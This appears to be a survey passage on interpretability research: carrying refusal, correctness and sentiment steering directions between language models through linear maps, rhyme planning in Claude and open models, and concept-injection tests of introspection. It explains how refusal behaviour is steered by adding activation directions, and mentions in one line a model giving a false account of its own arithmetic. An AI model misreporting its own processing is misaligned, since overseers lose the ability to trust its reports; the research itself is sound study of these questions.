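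*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar agreement for a model that was not used to train the features. The researchers first translated the activity of four models into a common space and trained one autoencoder there, with 32 features active at a time. Any two of the models overlapped by about 0.6, measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. That means they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, out of about 40 active in either model. When the researchers added an OLMo model, it overlapped with the others just as much.

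### Carrying a direction through a map

Similarity alone does not show that a finding will work in another model. Armstrong and colleagues directly tested whether directions transfer between models, using 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model could be the source or the target of a direction, giving 110 ordered pairs.

They carried three kinds of direction:

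- A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. When the team added the target's own refusal direction to its activity, it began to refuse harmless requests, such as "Name three jobs related to computer programming."
- A correctness direction is the average difference between a model's activity on correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. The team used it to choose among the answers to new questions, by picking the answer that lies farthest along it. The tests were ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
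- A sentiment direction is the difference between average activity on 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, which the team used to classify new reviews.

To connect two models, the researchers gave both the same unlabeled prompts and recorded the activity at the last token. They then fitted a linear map W from the source's activity X to the target's activity Y, with the averages subtracted from both, by minimizing

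‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The penalty λ keeps the map from fitting noise. The team then uses the map to translate the source model's activations on the labeled examples and computes the direction from the result, without using any labels from the target model.

They compared each carried direction with the target's own by its recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

E is the effect, such as the percentage of harmless requests that the target refuses, and E₀ is its value without any direction. If the target refuses 2% of harmless requests without any direction, 71% with its own refusal direction and 39% with one carried from another model, recovery is (39 − 2) / (71 − 2), or 54%.

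That is also the average recovery for refusal when the team fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, such as mathematics, law and science. The team also tried adding unlabeled prompts related to each direction: for refusal, harmful and harmless requests; for truth, possible answers to questions; and for sentiment, reviews. The table gives average recovery for truth and refusal, and accuracy for sentiment. The target models' own sentiment directions were 89.5% accurate, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

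| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal of harmless requests | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School math problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but with a random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

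A negative number means that choosing answers with the direction was less accurate than taking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The 16% for ARC is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Random directions created in the target model itself, without a map, also recovered at most 1% of refusal, so the carried refusal direction had a specific effect and did not merely disrupt the model.

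The difference in model size mattered little for refusal. With task prompts in the map, a direction carried from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction, and one carried the other way had 96% of the effect of the smaller model's own. Size mattered more for correctness on ARC, where the two smallest models were poor sources for some targets, but every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more of the effect. When the team moved the correctness and sentiment directions between base and instruction-tuned models, with task prompts in the map, recovery was 93 to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, but 61 to 92% for ARC.

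Refusal needed very few task prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery averaged 102% over 500 runs, although the weakest run reached only 44%. Correctness on ARC improved more gradually, from 16% without task prompts to 44% with ten questions per dataset and 88% with 200.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

A map can learn only from differences that appear in its training prompts. If none of them involves a harmful request, little in the data shows which part of the target's activity corresponds to the source's activity on harmful requests. Armstrong and colleagues express this as a coverage score between 0 and 1:

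c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Here δ is the direction in the source model, before the map, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix S shrinks each part of δ to a fraction s/(s + λ) of its length, where s is how much the training prompts vary along that part. Suppose δ has a part of length 4 with s = 9λ and, at right angles to it, a part of length 3 with s = λ. The first keeps 90% of its length, or 3.6, and the second keeps half, or 1.5. The length of δ falls from 5 to 3.9, so coverage is 3.9/5 = 0.78.

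If the two models' activity corresponds linearly on the prompts in question, coverage also limits how far the carried direction can differ from the target's own. The angle θ between them satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

apart from noise, where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave an average coverage of 0.88 for refusal, and task prompts raised it to 0.995. If κ were 1, the corresponding limits on the angle would be about 28° and 6°.

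Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to be higher when coverage was higher, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, coverage acted almost like a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage depends mainly on the source model and the prompts, so it cannot predict which pairs of models will work best. With ordinary questions, refusal recovery averaged 12% when Qwen2.5-7B was the target and 81% when Gemma-2-2B was.

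The ARC result shows that coverage can depend on the form of a prompt as well as its topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery was only 16%, because the correctness direction concerns a question followed by a possible answer, and those prompts contained only questions. Coverage also explains why an earlier paper by some of the same researchers found that maps between models fail outside the domain they were fitted on. In the new study, a map fitted on one domain predicted activity in the other eight worse than guessing each domain's average would, but a single map fitted on all nine did almost as well in each domain as a map fitted on that domain alone.

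### Transfers that failed or had little effect

Armstrong and colleagues describe three other studies from 2026 with less favorable results. In one, Syed used the same type of linear map to carry a direction associated with misaligned behavior across four model families. The carried direction changed the models' behavior, but random directions, used as a control, changed it about as much. In another, Agarwal found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. Armstrong's team did not see this decline for refusal, where their two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102%.

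Usama and Chang found that researchers can read the same information from several models even though it has little influence on what those models predict. Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment directions only as probes, so their results do not show that the target model uses that information. They measured an effect on behavior only for refusal.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (August 2026), Cárdenas Piepereit tried to carry a whole activation state between models, which is harder than carrying one direction. The study used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base. The first three process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, while the FLAN-T5 encoder lets each token also draw on later ones.

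Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to predict a target model's activity on a question from the source model's activity on the same question. On 20 new questions, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the target model's activity on that question than to its activity on any of the other 19, so chance accuracy was 5%. Accuracy was 45 to 50% for the three model pairs without FLAN-T5, but no better than chance from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5.

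Cárdenas Piepereit next tested whether the translated state affected what the target wrote, inserting it at the middle layer while the target processed the prompt "Answer:". The target then wrote 25 tokens, and Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether this text was closer to the source question than to the other 19. The control repeated the procedure with the state for an unrelated question.

| Source and target | Right question identified from the translated state | Right question identified from the target's text | Control |
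|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | Not significantly different |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | Not significantly different |

The positive result rests on 7 of 30 trials and is barely statistically significant. The failures are more informative, because the map predicted Mistral's activity about as well as Phi-3's, so predicting activity well did not guarantee an effect on output. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that this kind of transfer depends on architecture, but the study has only two target models, so a difference in training or in how Mistral handles an inserted state could also explain the failures. Cárdenas Piepereit interprets even the successful transfer as carrying over a pattern of activity that has an effect, not as evidence that the models share its meaning.

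### What a successful map shows

The highest recoveries are less surprising than they look. When the prompts used to fit a map include harmful and harmless requests, the map is trained to predict the target's activity on both. To do this, it has to translate the difference between the two kinds of request in the source into the difference between them in the target, and the team defined the target's refusal direction as that second difference. Almost any source model that clearly separates the two kinds of request along some direction should therefore give a high recovery.

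Armstrong and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading. A refusal direction built inside the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, against 103% for the transferred direction, so the transfer saved no work. They still regard the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 54% recovered with a map fitted to ordinary questions is arguably better evidence of a general correspondence, because those questions were not chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

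Carrying a direction from one model to another saves work for correctness and sentiment, because the labels from the first model help to find a direction that is hard to find in the second without them. Armstrong and colleagues compared the carried directions with the best they could build from the target's activity alone, using the same prompts without labels. On ARC, the unlabeled direction did worse than using none, with a recovery of −14%, while the carried direction recovered 88%. For sentiment, the unlabeled direction was 22 points less accurate than the target's own labeled direction, while the carried direction was about as accurate as the labeled one.

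These tests do not show how either model computes its position along a direction. One model might recognize a harmful request from a few telling words, while another might work out what the request would lead to. As long as they agree on the prompts that researchers use, the map will connect their refusal directions without showing that they could disagree on a request phrased in an unusual way. Similarly, the six models in which Schiffman found a shared axis for singular and plural may identify the subject in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues carried only directions between models, and did not test whether circuits or sparse autoencoder features would carry over through such maps.

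Like Schiffman's translations, a map requires recordings from inside both models, so outsiders cannot fit one to a closed model. The model's owner could, but it could also look for the direction directly in that model. A direction from an open model might still save the owner some labeling or give it a second estimate to compare with its own.

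## Planning a rhyme: found in Claude, looked for in small models

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far in open models first, then asked whether larger or closed models share them. But they first found rhyme planning in a closed model. In 2025, a team at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the company also traced addition, picks a possible rhyme for the end of a line before it starts writing the line. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

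### "Rabbit" on the line break

Claude was asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic explains that this second line had to both rhyme and make sense. A model could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. Anthropic's team expected to find improvisation.

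They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Claude arrived at the word, and found the following sequence.

1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. On the line break, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As Claude writes the second line, the "rabbit" features favor words that lead up to a rabbit. For example, they promote "like" through features that respond to comparisons.
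4. At the end of the line, they raise the score of "rabbit" itself.

The team tested this by changing features on the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its ending. Then, at one token of the prompt at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. The final word changed only when they did this on the line break.

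The position test used a single poem, but the team also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. One line that had rhymed with "light" now ended "upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% measures how reliably Claude writes toward an inserted word, not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

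Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model and the transcoder are private. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which convert a model's activity into readable text. The text showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a simple couplet on "rabbit." This suggests that a later Claude model also plans, but reading its activity is not a causal test.

### Jacopin's three claims

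Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits Anthropic's result into three claims that researchers can test separately:

- the intervention works at only one position in the text;
- that position is the line break;
- features for the coming rhyme are already active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is compatible with improvisation, because an intervention just before the last word can push the model straight toward a different word whether or not it had a plan. The evidence for planning comes from the other two claims.

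Jacopin tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion, using six public cross-layer transcoders. Most of the test poems stopped just before their final word. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", so the next word should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme, added a feature for "around", and repeated this at every token in the prompt.

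The first claim held. Jacopin examined 444 combinations of a poem and an added feature, and 247 had a detectable effect. In all 247, the effect was greatest at the final token, right before the rhyme. But random features also had their largest effects there, so the position mainly shows where an intervention most influences the next word. Only two of the seven main setups raised the added word's probability enough to change the text, one with Gemma (to 0.48) and one with Llama (to 0.85).

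Neither of the last two claims held in these tests. Interventions on the line break left the probability of the added word at or near its starting value, and features for the rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line.

One objection is that a model with a single word left to write has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off after the third line, intervened on the line break and let the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma with one of the transcoders, the added word "around" opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the effect had faded by the end of the line, and the rhyme did not follow the added word. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about."

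The last test used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. Copying all the activity on the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without copying. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the test could have detected a true rate of about 1.4%. The activity on the line break did differ between the paired poems, so it held some information about the preceding word, but Gemma did not use that information to choose the rhyme.

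### Limits of the negative result

Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The largest transcoder in the study had 2.5 million features, about a twelfth as many as Anthropic's, and the others had far fewer. A smaller set could lack a feature for a planned word.

The two studies also found their features differently. Anthropic's team started from a finished line and traced back to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin searched each transcoder for features that promote rhyming words, because no software was available to trace back through these transcoders at the study's scale. This search favors features that act just before the model writes a word and could miss a plan stored in some other form. Many of the features Jacopin suppressed were also inactive where the intervention worked, so suppressing them did not remove an active plan.

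The patching test avoids both problems, but only for Gemma. Llama rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the paired poems, too few to detect a change. All four were base models, and they did not rhyme at all on bare prompts. A lead-in of rhyming lines raised the best rate to 78%. Jacopin's results therefore apply to models with weak rhyming skills and provide no evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A second study supports the result for Gemma. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) helps explain how a small model can rhyme without a plan. It describes representations of speech sounds in Llama 3.2 1B and an attention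 head that promotes this information during rhyming.

Yet Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma sometimes planned when writing computer programs. One task was to sort pairs of items by their second element, which the code had to select with a "1" because the programming language counts from zero. A feature that promoted this "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the team suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. So whether Gemma plans can depend on the task.

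### Planning in larger Qwen models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To say that a model plans, it requires evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it needs no plan to write "is" next.

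The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. Smaller models also made mistakes when they had the answer. In a similar counting task, they worked out the right number but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

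Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the upcoming word. Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five on questions the models had gotten wrong made the models much better at choosing "an", even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. These middle-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not use it reliably.

Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen models retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60% of the time.

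To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written under the intervention, then had the model complete each line with the intervention on. The new rhyme was equally likely in both cases, so the model had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it. Jacopin cites this study as a reproduction of rhyme planning, but for couplets it supports only forward planning. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word a few tokens before writing it, for example before the phrase "in the night".

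Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning emerges late because it is hard to learn and simpler skills reduce a model's prediction error sooner. Ordinary training also does little to encourage planning. A model that would have chosen "a" where the training text has "an" still continues from "an". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more. If so, Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ from Jacopin's base models because of its training as well as its size.

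### Signs of planning from 1 billion parameters

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a different conclusion about small models. They tested 23 versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report planning in all of them, though it was weaker in small models. Their method needs no transcoder. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they add the following direction to the model's activity at one token of the first line:

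v = 1.5 × (average activity on "-ight" lines − average activity on "-ing" lines)

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the direction added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Adding the direction at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this alone is weak evidence of planning. The added direction changes the sound the second line has to match, much as editing the prompt would, so even an improvising model would respond to it at the end of the second line.

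A better test looks at the words between the first line and the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took the models' second lines, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in the ending. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the second line itself led toward it. Lines written under the intervention led toward the new rhyme at close to the usual rate, although the first line had not changed. Hanna and Ameisen's test was stricter in one respect, because their models still had access to the rhyme and a better-prepared line had to help beyond what that access provided.

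Maar and colleagues also steered 23 models toward a different answer to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and in all of them the choice of "a" or "an" shifted to match. But Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never chose "an" unaided. Steering tests whether changing the answer changes the article, which can happen even in models that don't yet reliably choose the right article.

Claude's plan was more specific than any that Maar and colleagues found. They tried to steer models toward "night" or "light", which rhyme. In the test they report, this changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Planning a particular word may require a larger model than planning a sound.

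### The line break in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Only those two Gemma models, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, responded strongly when Maar and colleagues steered at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They copied activity at all layers of a single token from a source poem into a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took the source poem's rhyme. The table gives some of the results, each based on 100 lines.

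| Model | Activity copied at last word of first line | Activity copied at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Changing its activity at the last word redirected the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, after which changing its activity at the line break did so instead. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the information from the last word to the line break. Copying what these heads passed on from the last word redirected the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced all the activity on the line break at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of poems.

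Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity on the line break. The larger the model, the more the probes did better there than on the first word of the second line, and the gap was clear in the largest model of each family. So in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break carries information about the rhyme that hardly affects what the model writes. A researcher who used only probes could have concluded that all three of the largest models plan the rhyme there.

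Ma and Rui do not know why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Gemma models tokenize the comma and the line break separately, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models still do not use the line break. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break is not essential. Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed well when they blocked its attention to the line break or the last word alone, and failed only when they blocked both.

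### Small models as evidence about large ones

The signs of planning do not all appear at the same size.

| Parameters | Signs of planning |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Steering shifts rhymes and articles from 1 billion; Gemma 2 sometimes plans in code; no sign that the line break controls the rhyme |
| 4 to 8 billion | Qwen3 has features for a coming word but often fails to choose "an" |
| 9 to 14 billion | Qwen3-14B reliably chooses "an"; Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but Gemma-3-12B does not |
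| 27 to 32 billion | Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, but Qwen3-32B does not |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.1-70B does not use the line break |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Specific words on the line break shape the whole line in some poems |

Jacopin's negative result and Anthropic's positive one can both be correct, because they concern different models. Researchers who studied only the smallest open models would have had good evidence that those models choose a rhyme at the last moment, but they would have been wrong to extend that conclusion to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

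Testing larger open models would not have been enough to avoid the mistake. Someone using Llama-3.1-70B as the closest open stand-in for a large closed model would have found no use of the line break, but would have found it in Gemma 2, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Size matters for some of these abilities, especially within the Qwen3 family, but does not determine where a model stores its plan. The ability to rhyme does not reveal the method either, since Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both complete a couplet.

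## Reporting internal states: injected concepts and the global workspace

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, but models' reports about their own processing might sometimes be accurate. Anthropic has found that Claude models sometimes detect a concept that a researcher has added to their internal activity, and that a small part of a model's activity holds most of what it can report and reason with. As with rhyme planning, both findings came from closed models, and other researchers have since looked for the same effects in open ones.

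### Adding a concept and asking about it

A model that writes "I am thinking about the sea" may only be continuing a conversation plausibly. To check such a report, a researcher needs to know what the model was representing when it wrote it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put a known concept into the model's internal activity, a method called concept injection. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and covers nine Claude models.

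1. Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded its activity just before the reply, and subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference, v, is a direction for that word's concept.
2. A prompt then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials.
3. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, Lindsey added the direction to the residual stream at one layer:

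   h′ = h + αv

   where α is the strength of the injection.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before using the word for that concept. The order matters because a model that has started writing about volcanoes could infer from its own text that something is pushing it toward that topic.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept took over the reply and the model no longer answered the question.

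Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The added direction might make a model say yes to anything, so Lindsey added the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The direction might also push the model to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it might be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

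The two Opus models were the most capable that Lindsey tested, but among the other models, success did not follow capability closely. Base models often claimed to detect injected concepts when there were none, and none detected real ones at a rate above its own false-alarm rate. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusing requests. Some gave many false alarms, while others did better than the standard versions, probably because some older Claude models are reluctant to take part in such exercises.

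### Replications in open-weight models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B, with 821 concepts and almost 88,000 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested 500 concepts on the much smaller Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials per concept.

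| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Also named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20% or more | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7 to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3 to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.2% on average | About 18 to 25% | 0% |

The naming figure for Gemma combines two of the study's results. When Gemma detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66.1% of the time for concepts it nearly always detected. By this estimate, Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.

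The rates are not strictly comparable because Lindsey's 20% comes from the best layer and strength, whereas Lederman and Mahowald averaged over strengths and left out incoherent replies. The samples without injections are also small. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Detection rates also varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them. Macar and colleagues found that the model did best with concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and scorpions, and missed abstract ones such as irony and karma, along with some everyday objects such as pillows. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

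The best layer for injection also varied. In Gemma, the team injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, close to the depth that worked best in Claude. In Llama and Qwen, detection peaked at layer 30, within the first third of each network. Testing only the depth that worked in Claude would have underestimated how well both models detect injected concepts.

Smaller models can also succeed with the right prompt or training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites Vogel's replication in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which depended on suitable prompting, and work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to notice steering. The trained model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to name injected concepts it had not seen during training. The two training results don't show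 what models do without such training, because the training may install a mechanism made for this one task.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a measure from psychology that takes both kinds of error into account:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that detects 38% of injections and gives false alarms 1% of the time has a d′ of about 2, while one that says yes equally often with and without injections has a d′ of 0. To check that their procedure could detect a real ability, the researchers applied it to a model trained to notice steering, which reached a d′ of 5.15 on new concepts.

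### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is wrong without identifying what. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If detection depended on the content of the injected concept, wrong guesses should resemble that concept, but they did not. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

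Three further experiments separate noticing from naming.

- In the original setup, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, correct naming rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points, while detection rose by at most 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it named the right concept much less often, but detection did not depend on continued injection in this way.
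- Wrong guesses came earlier in a reply than correct ones, as if the injection needed time to push the model toward its own topic.

The researchers conclude that the models name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. They compare this to an influential 1970s account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

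They also found a tendency to say yes that Lindsey's controls would have missed. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say so of themselves. Even at a layer and injection strength where Qwen reported injected thoughts more often in itself than in another model, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection of injected thoughts was still higher than any of these rates, so the prompt accounts for a good part of the effect but not all of it.

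Output rates can also understate what a model registers. When the models denied detecting anything, activity in their middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in runs without an injection. The late layers then suppressed this signal, so it could not be seen from the replies alone.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a different objection. It accepts that detection is accurate but questions whether the model is representing its own state, in effect "there is a thought here that I did not produce". The model might instead be responding to irregularity of any kind, as a reader might find a sentence odd without thinking about their own mind, and calling it an injected thought because the prompt suggested one. If so, models should confuse an altered internal state with a strange input. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that they cannot reliably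 tell the two apart.

Some evidence points the other way. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. When asked about their thoughts, all the Claude models did better than chance at naming the concept while still copying the sentence correctly, so the injection did not simply make them misread the text. Macar and colleagues report that no single linear confound explains detection. Neither result shows that a model represents its own state, and Lindsey concedes that the Claude experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

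Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Lindsey's criteria for introspection require a report to be accurate and to be caused by the state it describes, through an internal route that includes a representation of that state. The representation can cover only one property of the thought, such as its being unusual, so content-agnostic detection counts as a limited kind of introspection. But detecting an unusual thought without identifying it is of little use to someone who wants to rely on a model's account of its reasoning.

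### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words, then studied what else those representations do.

An older method, the logit lens, takes the activity in a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activity into scores for tokens. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which is nearly true of the last layers but not of earlier ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a correction for this difference.

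1. Consider a tiny change to the activity h at layer ℓ and token t. The change affects the final layer's activity at that token and at every later token t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.
2. Average the Jacobian over tokens and over 1,000 ordinary passages:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

   This keeps what a pattern of activity generally leads the model to say and averages out effects specific to one passage.
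3. For a new prompt, multiply the activity by J_ℓ and convert the result into scores:

   lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns activity into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. At the output, the first promotes "has" and the second promotes "spider". If the activity in a middle layer is (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "has" first. But if later layers on average swap the two numbers, the J-lens turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and ranks "spider" first.

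Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, gives an example from the open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and led the list from layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens did not clearly show the spider until about layer 26.

### The workspace claim

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain does most of its work in specialized systems that run without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can use. Anthropic's team tested whether the representations that the J-lens finds play a similar role. They use "conscious access" to mean only that information is available for report and reasoning, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

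Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that promotes it at a given layer. The J-space is the activity that a few of these vectors can jointly describe. The researchers estimated how many are active at once by adding vectors until the next one improved the description no more than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25. Together, these vectors accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in activity, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

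The J-space showed workspace-like properties only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers, the words on the list made little sense, and in the last layers they were mostly the next token.

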